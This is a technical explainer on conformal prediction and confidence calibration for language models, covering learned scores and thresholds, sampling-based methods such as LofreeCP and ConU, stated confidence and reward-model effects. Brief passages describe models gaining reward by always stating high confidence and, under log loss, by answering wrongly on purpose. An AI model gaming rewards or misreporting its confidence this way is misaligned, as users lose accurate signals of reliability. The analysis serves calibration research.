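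The Gemma result shows that a model with poor token probabilities can still contain the information needed for smaller prediction sets. It doesn't show how much of that information was in the logits, because the network took both the logits and the activations as input. A classifier that uses activations is close to a self-knowledge probe. Training a version on the logits alone would show how much of the gain came from repairing them.

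Vishwakarma and colleagues also used the sets to improve the models' answers. They removed the options outside the set, relabelled the rest from A and asked the question again. With softmax probabilities, this made no significant difference on four-option MMLU, but it raised Phi-3's accuracy on the 15-option version from 53.5% to 58.1%. Smaller sets sometimes helped further. Gemma 2's accuracy on ten-option MMLU was 53.8% before pruning, 53.9% after pruning with softmax probabilities and 57.9% after pruning with CP-OPT.

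### Why the threshold needs fresh questions

CP-OPT learns a threshold τ during training, then replaces it with one computed on separate calibration questions, because the score was trained using the correct answers to the training questions.

Memorisation is a real danger. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so with four options CP-OPT's network has about 10 million weights. If it learns to score every right answer in the training data at 0.99 or more, a threshold based on those questions would keep only options that score at least 0.99. If the right answer to a new question reaches 0.99 only 60% of the time, coverage would be 60% instead of 95%. A threshold based on fresh calibration questions would be low enough to cover about 95% of right answers, because the right answers to those questions would score as they do on new ones.

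Calibration-aware fine-tuning and temperature scaling also need separate questions, though temperature scaling has little room to overfit because it fits only one number. Strictly speaking, DACA should use separate questions too, even though it needs no labels, because its temperature depends on the questions it is fitted on.

Repairing the logits takes labelled questions, which are also needed to set the threshold. Someone with 500 of them would probably do better to use most for the threshold and adjust nothing more than a temperature. CP-OPT is more realistic when a large training set exists, as it does for MMLU.

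### Learning the threshold as well

Another way to shrink the sets is to leave the score alone and let the threshold vary. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, learn a function h(x) and keep every answer whose nonconformity score is at most h(x). When the goal is average coverage, their method chooses h to maximise

c × (coverage − (1 − α)) − average set size

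The number c is the weight the method gives to coverage. If coverage is too low, the method raises c, which favors larger sets, and if coverage is too high, it lowers c. Training alternates between improving h and adjusting c. With more than one such weight, the method can also aim for the right coverage in each of several groups of questions.

By Sadinle's theorem, a varying threshold can't make LAC's prediction sets smaller on average if the model's probabilities are correct. It can help when the probabilities are wrong in different ways on different questions, as they may be after instruction tuning. For instance, h could admit answers with smaller probabilities on the subjects where a chat model is most overconfident.

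Kiyani and colleagues report significantly smaller sets than an earlier conformal method on multiple-choice questions answered by a language model. But they learn h on the calibration data, so coverage holds only up to an error that depends on the sample size and the complexity of h. To get the exact guarantee, a user could subtract h(x) from the score and run split conformal prediction on fresh questions.

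Cherian and colleagues filter claims with a threshold that depends on the question, and they train the score at the same time so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. This requires knowing how the threshold moves when the score changes.

In ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold is the score of one calibration question, so it moves exactly as that score does. When the threshold depends on several features, a regression sets it, and the solution passes exactly through the scores of a few calibration questions. The threshold is then a weighted sum of those scores, and the weights stay fixed when the scores change slightly. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the score while accounting for the resulting change in the threshold.

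They used the method to find the best weighted combination of four scores for claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. One score was how often a claim recurred in repeated answers, and another came from a token probability. At an error rate of 10%, the combination kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for the recurrence score alone. Some of that gain must come from using four signals instead of one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also produced the labels by judging whether a reference answer supported each claim, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those judgements were.

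Their earlier tests on artificial data show a risk of training for small sets. When they trained a score to give short prediction intervals and constrained only average coverage, coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest. Coverage stayed almost even when they trained with a threshold that adapts to the features. CP-OPT also constrains only average coverage, so it could have the same weakness.

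Even after training, filtering a response to meet a 90% guarantee can remove most of it. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the guarantee vary between questions. For one question about shingles vaccines, filtering at 90% would have deleted nearly the whole answer, so the method kept almost all of it and reported a 63% chance that the remaining text contained no unsupported claim. Over many questions, the reported chances matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims.

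### Reasoning about ambiguity before scoring

Some uncertainty comes from the request rather than the model. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, try to make a robot planner's option probabilities reflect how ambiguous an instruction is. They use the same kind of lettered options as KnowNo, but the language model first reasons about what the person might have meant.

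Before the robot is in use, the language model proposes several plans for each of a set of example instructions, and a person marks the acceptable ones. The model then explains in writing why those plans fit the instruction and the others don't. The explanations go into a knowledge base.

For each new instruction, the system retrieves the stored examples with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The model proposes plans, reasons about them in the style of the examples, and then assigns probabilities to the option letters. Split conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a prediction set as usual.

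With this reasoning, the conformal threshold was lower than KnowNo's, and the robot asked fewer needless questions at the same guaranteed success rate. The threshold was lower because the acceptable plans had higher probabilities on the calibration tasks, so the system could exclude more of the improbable plans.

This may be compatible with the finding that reasoning before an answer pushes its probability towards 1, because the effect may depend on what the reasoning concludes. If the reasoning ends with "the person could mean either bowl", the planner can still spread the next letter's probability over both plans. If it settles on one bowl too early, the other gets almost no probability, and the planner has the same problem as any other model that reasons first.

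The knowledge base also must not share any tasks with the calibration set. Otherwise the system would retrieve a calibration task with an explanation of its right answer, and the resulting threshold would be too low for new instructions.

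## Does agreement among sampled answers make a better score?

A user who cannot see a model's logits can still ask it the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. An answer that appears in 27 of 30 replies gets a low nonconformity score, and one that appears once gets a high score. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models. They write that logit-based methods cannot handle Claude Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT because users have no access to the internals. This is not true of every closed model, since Yang obtained the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface. Closed models may offer a short list of token probabilities or none, so users have to check each model's documentation.

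### What counting can add

If the model answers with a single letter, counting sampled answers gives only a noisy estimate of a probability that the logits already provide. A letter with a probability of 0.7 makes up 70% of the samples on average, but with 30 samples the standard error of that share is about eight percentage points. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods for Qwen-72B and got prediction sets of nearly equal size, averaging 2.43 options with sampling and 2.33 with logits.

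Counting sampled answers loses more information when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. An option with a probability of 0.002 has only a 6% chance of appearing in 30 samples, so the counts lose most of the ranking among the unlikely options.

Counting is more useful for open questions, where the probability of one answer is split across many wordings. A user who groups the samples by meaning can estimate the answer's total probability, such as the 0.60 for Canberra in the earlier example.

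Counting sampled answers also helps when the model reasons before answering, because it shows disagreement between attempts that the final token's probability doesn't show. If the reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in the rest, about 18 of 30 replies would answer B and about 12 would answer C.

### LofreeCP: frequency and two tie-breakers

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, proposed LofreeCP, short for "logit-free conformal prediction". They calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 samples. But conformal prediction needs only a good ranking, so they settle for about 30. The method works as follows:

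1. Sample m replies to the question, cut each one at the first line break, comma or full stop, and remove differences in capitals, articles and punctuation.
2. Compute each distinct answer's frequency F(y), its share of the m replies.
3. Compute the normalised entropy of the question, H(x) = −Σ F(a) log F(a) / log m, which is 0 if all replies agree and 1 if they all differ.
4. Measure each answer's similarity S(y) to the commonest answer, using vectors that represent the meaning of the text. The commonest answer gets no similarity term.
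5. Combine the three into a nonconformity score:

s(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁ H(x) − λ₂ S(y)

If the samples for a calibration question don't include the right answer, that answer's score is infinite. The threshold then comes from the calibration scores as usual.

An answer's frequency alone is too coarse a score, since ten samples allow only ten different frequencies. In an invented example, ten replies to the first question give one answer six times and two others twice each. Ten replies to the second question give one answer twice and eight others once each. The weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2.

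| Answer | Frequency | Similarity to the commonest answer | Score from frequency alone | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, commonest | 0.6 | None | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| First question, close variant | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| First question, unrelated | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Second question, commonest | 0.2 | None | −0.20 | 0.27 |

Frequency alone gives the last three answers the same score, so a threshold must keep all of them or none. Adding entropy distinguishes answers to one question from answers to the other, and adding similarity distinguishes the two rarer answers to the first question. In an ablation on TriviaQA with 20 samples and an error rate of 20%, sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full score.

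Entropy cannot replace frequency, because it is the same for every answer to a question. Similarity can have the odd side effect of making a less common answer score better than the most common one. With the weights above, this would happen if their frequencies were 0.3 and 0.4 and the less common answer had a similarity of 0.9.

### How LofreeCP compares with logit-based scores

Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP on open-weight models so they could compare it with three logit-based methods: ordinary split conformal prediction with length-normalised probabilities, SAPS, and conformal language modelling, which samples answers until a calibrated stopping rule is met. The table compares LofreeCP's average set size with that of the best of the three. Llama 2 13B is a base model, while WizardLM and Vicuna are chat-tuned.

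| Model | Dataset | Error rate | LofreeCP | Best logit-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 25% | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Llama 2 13B | WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | WebQuestions | 40% | 2.68 | 2.86 |
| WizardLM 13B | TriviaQA | 25% | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| WizardLM 13B | TriviaQA | 30% | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| WizardLM 13B | WebQuestions | 45% | 2.87 | 3.02 |
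| Vicuna 7B | TriviaQA | 47.5% | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Vicuna 7B | WebQuestions | 57.5% | 1.73 | 1.88 |

On TriviaQA at a 25% error rate, Llama 2's sets averaged 1.59 answers with ordinary split conformal prediction and 1.55 with conformal language modelling, and LofreeCP's sets were smaller than both. LofreeCP usually did better, but it clearly lost twice, each time at the strictest error rate tested for the model and dataset in question. At a strict error rate, the threshold has to admit right answers that appeared only once in 30 samples, and many wrong answers also appear once. Token probabilities can still rank these rare answers.

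LofreeCP should help chat models more than base models if tuning damages the logits and sampling avoids the damage, but the results are mixed. On TriviaQA at 40% error, its sets were 22% smaller than the best logit-based method's for WizardLM and 7% smaller for the Llama 2 base model. At 30% error, they were about 11% smaller for both, and at 25% LofreeCP did much worse for WizardLM. The prompt, a plain list of 32 solved questions, also suited a base model better than a chat model.

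Again with the Llama 2 base model, LofreeCP gave the smallest sets in nine of 16 MMLU subjects and tied for the smallest in three. This is surprising because LofreeCP can only approximate the letter probabilities. The gain may come from its entropy term and two tuned weights, which the logit-based methods lacked. One could add both to a logit-based score, since the option probabilities also have an entropy.

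Su and colleagues chose the weights on separate validation questions, but they judged each choice using thresholds from the calibration questions. The weights therefore depend slightly on the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee does not strictly hold. With 5,000 calibration questions from TriviaQA, the effect was negligible, and Llama 2's coverage stayed within 0.3 points of its target.

Set size also depends on the sampling settings. For Llama 2 13B, the sets were smallest at a temperature of 0.75 and generally shrank as the number of samples rose from 10 to 40.

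### ConU and SConU

LofreeCP treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. *ConU* (2024), short for "conformal uncertainty", groups the samples by meaning first. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, the score of a sampled answer y is

U(y) = 1 − λ F(y) − (1 − λ) (1/K) Σ_k S(y, y_k) F(y_k)

Here F is the share of samples in a group, K is the number of groups, and S is the similarity between y and an answer from group k. An answer scores well if its group is large and it resembles answers in other large groups. When all samples agree, the score is zero.

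For each calibration question, ConU finds the sampled answers that match the reference in meaning, picks the one most similar to it, and uses that answer's uncertainty as the calibration score. The threshold therefore reflects how uncertain the model was about answers known to be correct. The tests covered seven chat-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. In the review's tables, ConU averages 92.0% coverage and 2.53 answers per set.

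Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, added a check for questions that differ from the calibration data. SConU measures the entropy u of the model's output for each question and computes a p-value for the new one:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with entropy of at least u) / (n + 1)

If three of 199 calibration questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. This is below the 5% significance level, so the system declines to answer. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only calibration questions whose own prediction sets, calibrated on the other questions, contain the right answer. If only one of the three meets this condition, p falls to 0.01.

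The check flags questions on which the model is unusually uncertain, so it will miss a subject on which the model is confidently wrong. If a chat model gives the same answer every time to an unfamiliar question, the entropy is zero and p is 1, its maximum. SConU also declines up to about 5% of the questions that do belong to the calibration population at that significance level.

### When no sample is right

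A prediction set made of sampled answers cannot contain an answer the model never produced, so no score can bring the error rate below the share of questions on which every sample is wrong. Suppose a model's chance of giving the right answer in one sample is 0.5 on 70% of questions, 0.05 on another 20%, and zero on the remaining 10%. The table shows how often at least one sample is right.

| Questions | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
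|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, chance 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 20%, chance 0.05 | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |
| 10%, chance 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 78.0% | 85.7% | 89.9% |

With 30 samples, the lowest achievable error rate is about 14%, and no number of samples brings it below 10%. If a user requests a 5% error rate, the threshold becomes infinite and each prediction set contains every sampled answer, but coverage is still only 85.7%.

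Sharpening can raise this floor. For example, if instruction tuning cut the chance of 0.05 to 0.005, 30 samples per question would include a right answer for only 73% of questions, and the floor would rise to 27%. Logits would still give that rare answer a score if someone proposed it as a candidate.

In the SConU paper, Wang and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error rate by dividing the number of calibration questions with no acceptable sample by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration questions. If 143 of 1,000 questions have no acceptable sample, the estimate is 143/1,001, or 14.3%. A user can compute this before choosing a target error rate.

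Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, ran LofreeCP on TriviaQA with the Llama 2 7B base model. As they raised the target coverage from 68% to 75%, actual coverage stayed between 64% and 65%. This ceiling depends on the model and the number of samples. Su and colleagues reached 80% on the same dataset with the larger Llama 2 13B.

Some methods seem to avoid the floor by removing calibration questions that have no right sample. SConU reports that ConU does this. ConU reports that coverage held even at error rates of 5% and 1%, but such a result can apply only to questions whose samples almost always include a right answer. If 20% of a user's questions have no right sample and the sets cover 95% of the others, overall coverage is 76%.

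### Responses to the sampling floor

COPU adds the right answer to the candidates when sampling misses it. It then feeds each candidate back to the model, multiplies the candidate's token probabilities, applies a softmax to these products and uses LAC. With five samples per question, coverage on TriviaQA stayed within about half a percentage point of every target from 68% to 75%.

COPU adds the right answer for test questions as well as calibration questions, which is possible only on a benchmark. For a new question, the right answer is unknown, so the real coverage would again be limited by what the model produces. COPU is better understood as a way to measure a model's uncertainty on questions with known answers. It also needs logits, and the six models it was tested on were all base models.

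The softmax makes the score depend on agreement again. The products lie between 0 and 1, so with five candidates even a product of 1 becomes at most e/(e + 4), or about 0.40. If all the samples give the right answer, there is only one candidate and its value is 1. The score therefore gets worse as the number of different answers grows, even for an answer with a very high token probability.

Another approach is to calibrate the number of samples. It counts how many samples the model needs to give a right answer to each calibration question, then takes a conformal quantile of these counts. SConU tested this approach with a permitted failure rate of 10%, and four chat models failed to produce a right answer on 8% to 9% of questions from TriviaQA and from MedMCQA.

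TRON, a method in the review, controls this sampling error first and then the error from filtering the samples. If each is at most 10%, the combined error is at most 19% (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1). But if more than 10% of the calibration questions never get a correct answer from the model, no finite number of samples is enough, so the error floor remains.

Conformal prediction with query oracle (CPQ) works with a limited number of queries. It estimates the probability that the next sample will be a new answer, and uses this to decide whether to sample again and how much uncertainty the final set should express. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. With 20 samples and three answers seen once, it is 15%. The estimate measures how likely the model is to produce something new, not how likely it is to be wrong, so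 it is zero even if the model gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* drops prediction sets. The model gives one answer with an uncertainty score, and the user sees "I don't know" instead if the score is above a conformal threshold. The right answer doesn't have to be among any samples. To show answers to at least half of all questions, the user sets the threshold at the median uncertainty of the calibration questions.

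A second bound concerns how often the shown answers are right. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are right and the threshold keeps 75% of those. The system then shows right answers to 45% of all questions. If it answers half of all questions, 0.45/0.5 = 90% of the shown answers are right. The proof treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, but it is only an estimate. With 100 calibration questions, the estimate's standard error would be about five percentage points, so this bound is less exact than an ordinary coverage guarantee.

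### Agreement can repeat overconfidence

All the samples come from the same model, so if tuning has concentrated its probability on fewer answers, the samples will agree more often too. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.98 will repeat that answer in all 30 samples 55% of the time, whether or not that probability is well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped 50 samples per question by meaning and still found many tuned models overconfident.

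Raising the sampling temperature would make the sampled answers more varied, much as temperature scaling softens visible logits. Su and colleagues found that temperatures above 0.75 made the prediction sets larger for a base model, but a chat model with a sharpened output distribution might need a higher temperature.

As with logits, overconfidence does not harm conformal prediction if it leaves the ranking of answers intact. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* directly compares the rankings from perplexity and semantic entropy on a tuned model, Gemma 3 4B. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers vary in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of each.

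| Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 44% |
| Simple questions from Wikidata | 71% | 73% |
| SciQ | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 53% | 55% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% | 70% |

Each measure performs best on three datasets, and most of the differences are small. The exception is TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy ranks answers worse than chance. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it more consistently than it states the truth. These figures are based on one answer per question, so they don't directly measure the ranking within a prediction set.

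### The review of 106 studies

Ashby and colleagues found that the logit-free methods they tested had smaller prediction sets on average than the logit-based ones. The logit-free methods also had a lower coverage error, mainly because they fell short of their coverage targets less often. The researchers had expected these methods to do worse because sampling gives a noisier signal, but they suggest that it also avoids miscalibrated token probabilities and captures meaning more directly.

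These results come from different papers, though, so the two groups differ in much more than their scores. The researchers matched methods on datasets and target coverage, but they acknowledge differences in models, calibration sets, temperatures and other settings, and they describe their tables as a guide, not an empirical comparison. For example, the logit-based entries include LLaMA-13B, a model from early 2023 whose prediction sets average 3.28 options on MMLU, while ConU's models include Llama 3 70B.

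If two methods are tested on different mixes of easy and hard questions, the worse method can look better on average. Suppose logit-based sets average 1.2 answers on easy questions and 3.0 on hard ones, and logit-free sets are slightly larger, and therefore worse, on both, at 1.3 and 3.2. If three quarters of the logit-based results come from hard questions and three quarters of the logit-free results come from easy ones, the overall averages are 2.55 for logit-based sets and 1.78 for logit-free sets.

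Removing questions with no correct sampled answer could produce a similar bias, because the remaining questions are easier for the model. Coverage error is also weak evidence about a score, since the coverage guarantee holds for any score. Coverage shortfalls more likely come from a change of subject, a small calibration set or a departure from the standard procedure. The review's comparison includes some tests under changed conditions.

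The label "logit-free" is not reliable. *TECP* applies it to a score based on token entropy, which normally requires token probabilities to compute.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, but they show no consistent winner. For SCOPE-Gen, a method that builds its sets one sample at a time, the review lists average set sizes of 1.20 answers with logits and 1.26 without, at the same coverage. Ye and colleagues' test also slightly favoured logits, but LofreeCP beat logit-based scores in most of its tests. The review's average does not show that agreement is the better score for a chat model whose logits are available.

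Evidence is limited for models that don't expose their logits. Only 19% of the models in the reviewed studies were closed, and none came from Anthropic. Many of the logit-free methods were tested on GPT-3.5, which Ashby and colleagues no longer consider representative.

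## Can the model be asked how sure it is?

Showing the model an answer and asking how likely it is to be right takes less compute than sampling the same question 30 times. The model can state a percentage, or it can choose a phrase from a scale such as "very low" to "very high", and the researcher then converts the phrase to a number. Both are forms of verbalised confidence.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied at Anthropic, also begins with a question. The model judges whether a proposed answer is true, but the score is the probability of the token "True", whatever the model goes on to write. With "True" and "False" as the only options, it is

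P(True) = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

P(True) is therefore a logit-based score, and instruction tuning can distort these two logits like any others. Its advantage is that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" no longer split probability between them, since the model labels each separately with one word. Subtracting any of the three confidences from 1 gives a nonconformity score.

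### The early case for stated confidence

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidences chat models stated were often better calibrated than a baseline that measured agreement among ten sampled answers. They asked five models 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, plus 817 from TruthfulQA. One prompt asked for a single guess and its probability. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. The ECEs in the table follow the study in squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

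| Chat model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, one guess | TriviaQA, four guesses | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
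| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking the model for four guesses helped most on SciQ. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help.

The verbal scale worked too, but its calibration depended on the number assigned to each phrase. Tian and colleagues first took the numbers from a survey of 123 people, which gave ChatGPT an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ. When they replaced each number with the model's measured accuracy for that phrase on other questions, the ECE fell to 0.064.

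Calibration improved more than ranking did. Tian and colleagues also measured average accuracy as a system answers more and more questions, starting with the most confident. On SciQ, switching from sampling to four guesses lowered this average from 0.786 to 0.667 for Claude 1 and from 0.707 to 0.648 for Llama 2, even though ECE improved for both models. The average hardly changed for GPT-4. The measure also depends on overall accuracy, which can differ because the two methods can choose different answers, so it doesn't test ranking alone. Still, these results give no reason to expect smaller prediction sets from stated confidence.

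The baseline was also weak because it estimated the model's probabilities from ten samples, which gives confidence only in steps of 10 points. The study did not compare stated confidence with the model's logits.

### Rating every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2026. They showed each model the four options of an MMLU question one at a time, as if each were the model's own answer, and asked for its confidence in each. With the chat template, the average ECE over six models was 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.50 for a seven-step verbal scale and 0.29 for P(True). Qwen3 30B's ECE was 0.68 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True).

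The two results can both hold because the models rated different sets of answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and states 90% confidence in every answer it rates. If it rates only its own answers, as in the 2023 study, its confidence is 10 points too high. If it rates all four options for each question, only 25% of the rated answers are right, so its confidence is 65 points too high.

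Qwen3 30B seems to have behaved much like this. A model that stated 93% for every option would have an ECE of 0.68. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), would be 0.65. The reported Brier score was 0.637, which is consistent with nearly constant percentages but doesn't prove that the model gave them. If the percentages were constant, they could not be used to rank the options.

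The later study also differed in using newer open-weight models and real token probabilities. For each option, the researchers selected a percentage from 0 to 100 instead of letting the model write one freely. They took the percentage with the highest log-probability, after correcting for how probable that number was without the question.

Rating every option is closer to what conformal prediction needs, because a prediction set has to exclude wrong candidates as well as include the right one. Even P(True) did badly on this task. Stating 25% for every option would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and only Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) beat that, at 0.1825. Tuning also affects the confidence obtained by asking. The base models' average ECEs were 0.10 for P(True), 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for the verbal scale, all lower than those of the chat models.

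### More confidence in its own answers

A chat model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as the model's own reply, or in the user's turn, and then asked how confident the model was. They call the difference an ownership bias. The table gives the ECE with the answer in the assistant's turn first, then in the user's turn.

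| Chat model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.233 → 0.161 | 0.513 → 0.437 | 0.441 → 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.113 → 0.022 | 0.414 → 0.394 | 0.451 → 0.426 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.214 → 0.212 | 0.654 → 0.461 | 0.545 → 0.134 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.194 → 0.149 | 0.676 → 0.329 | 0.567 → 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.655 → 0.403 | 0.713 → 0.592 | 0.548 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.318 → 0.192 | 0.677 → 0.362 | 0.456 → 0.265 |

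The average gaps were 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. Average confidence was also 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum ranged from 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% in the user's.

This is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users, which should raise confidence in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the effect may not depend only on whose turn contains the answer.

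The bias also appears beyond multiple-choice questions and open-weight models. On GSM8K maths problems, the average ECE gaps were 0.14, 0.08 and 0.14, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11 on MMLU.

The remedy requires no training: move the answer to the user's turn before asking about it. With the verbal scale, this lowered the chat models' average ECE to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. With P(True) and stated percentages, the chat models remained worse calibrated than the base models.

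The study doesn't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether this would shrink prediction sets. If the move lowered every confidence by the same amount, the sets would stay the same. But some wrong answers dropped from as much as 60% confidence in the assistant's turn to almost none in the user's, so the ranking probably improves as well.

Models favour their own wrong answers even when nothing indicates who wrote them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had models rate several possible answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. The models' own wrong answers got about as much confidence as the reference answers, and 4 points more than wrong answers from other models. Moving an answer to the user's turn can't remove this part of the problem, because the wrong answer is still plausible to the model that produced it.

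### Reward models prefer confident wording

One cause of the overconfidence is the reward model used in RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models and appended random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even when the response was bad. A language model trained on such rewards can get higher rewards by always stating high confidence.

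They proposed two corrections. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, computes the reward r̂ for what remains and adjusts it:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(c − 0.5)

Here r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and c is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. If r̂ is 1.5 and r̄ is 1.0, stating 0.9 raises the reward to 1.9 and stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.1. If r̂ is 0.5, the effect reverses, and stating 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.1. Neither method needs the correct answers, so both treat a response that the reward model scores highly as if it were correct.

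The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | SciQ, ECE | SciQ, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 58.9% | 0.093 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 58.2% | 0.068 | 65.1% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.222 | 51.1% | 0.096 | 50.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 55.7% | 0.027 | 61.2% |
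| PPO-C | 0.046 | 58.4% | 0.032 | 58.9% |

The paper describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but here it lowered the ECE on both datasets, probably because accuracy rose. The third row is better evidence for the proposed cause, because the AUROC fell almost to chance when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model judged the replies.

Both corrections improved calibration, but neither clearly improved how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. In the most extreme case, PPO-M reduced Mistral 7B's ECE on SciQ to 0.011, but the AUROC was 50.9%, close to chance. The model answered 89% of the questions correctly, so stating a confidence of about 89% every time would produce the same result, and such a constant score would be useless for conformal prediction.

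### Rewarding accurate statements

Later methods do use the right answers. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train reasoning models to state a confidence q after their answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

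The average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. Because p² grows with p, finding better answers still increases the model's average reward.

Log loss also favours q = p, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it would sometimes let a model score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn zero. Under the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the 50% answer earns 0.25 on average.

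Damani and colleagues report that their method substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, on both familiar and new kinds of question, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. Their method also outperformed classifiers trained to assign a confidence afterwards.

A Brier penalty should help conformal prediction more than a low ECE does, because it favors confidence estimates that separate easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If the model always states 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated and its average penalty is 0.21. If it states 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is only 0.17.

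*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same difference between correctness and Brier score as its reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model directly, with a Brier score computed from the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence tokens. All three methods require training the model, which users of a closed model usually cannot do.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Without such training, it is hard to say which of the two ranks answers better, because the result depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang had five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters give an answer and a stated probability in the same reply. They then kept the answers fixed and computed their token probabilities in different contexts. These are averages over four datasets:

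| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 70.2% |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 56.8% |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 75.7% |

The two token probabilities have nearly the same ECE, but one is underconfident, averaging 0.15, and the other is overconfident, averaging 0.73. The AUROC was higher with the original prompt for every model and dataset. Stated confidence usually ranked answers better than token probabilities computed after the bare question, but worse than those computed with the original prompt. When the models instead chose a letter from listed options, the context never changed which score ranked answers better.

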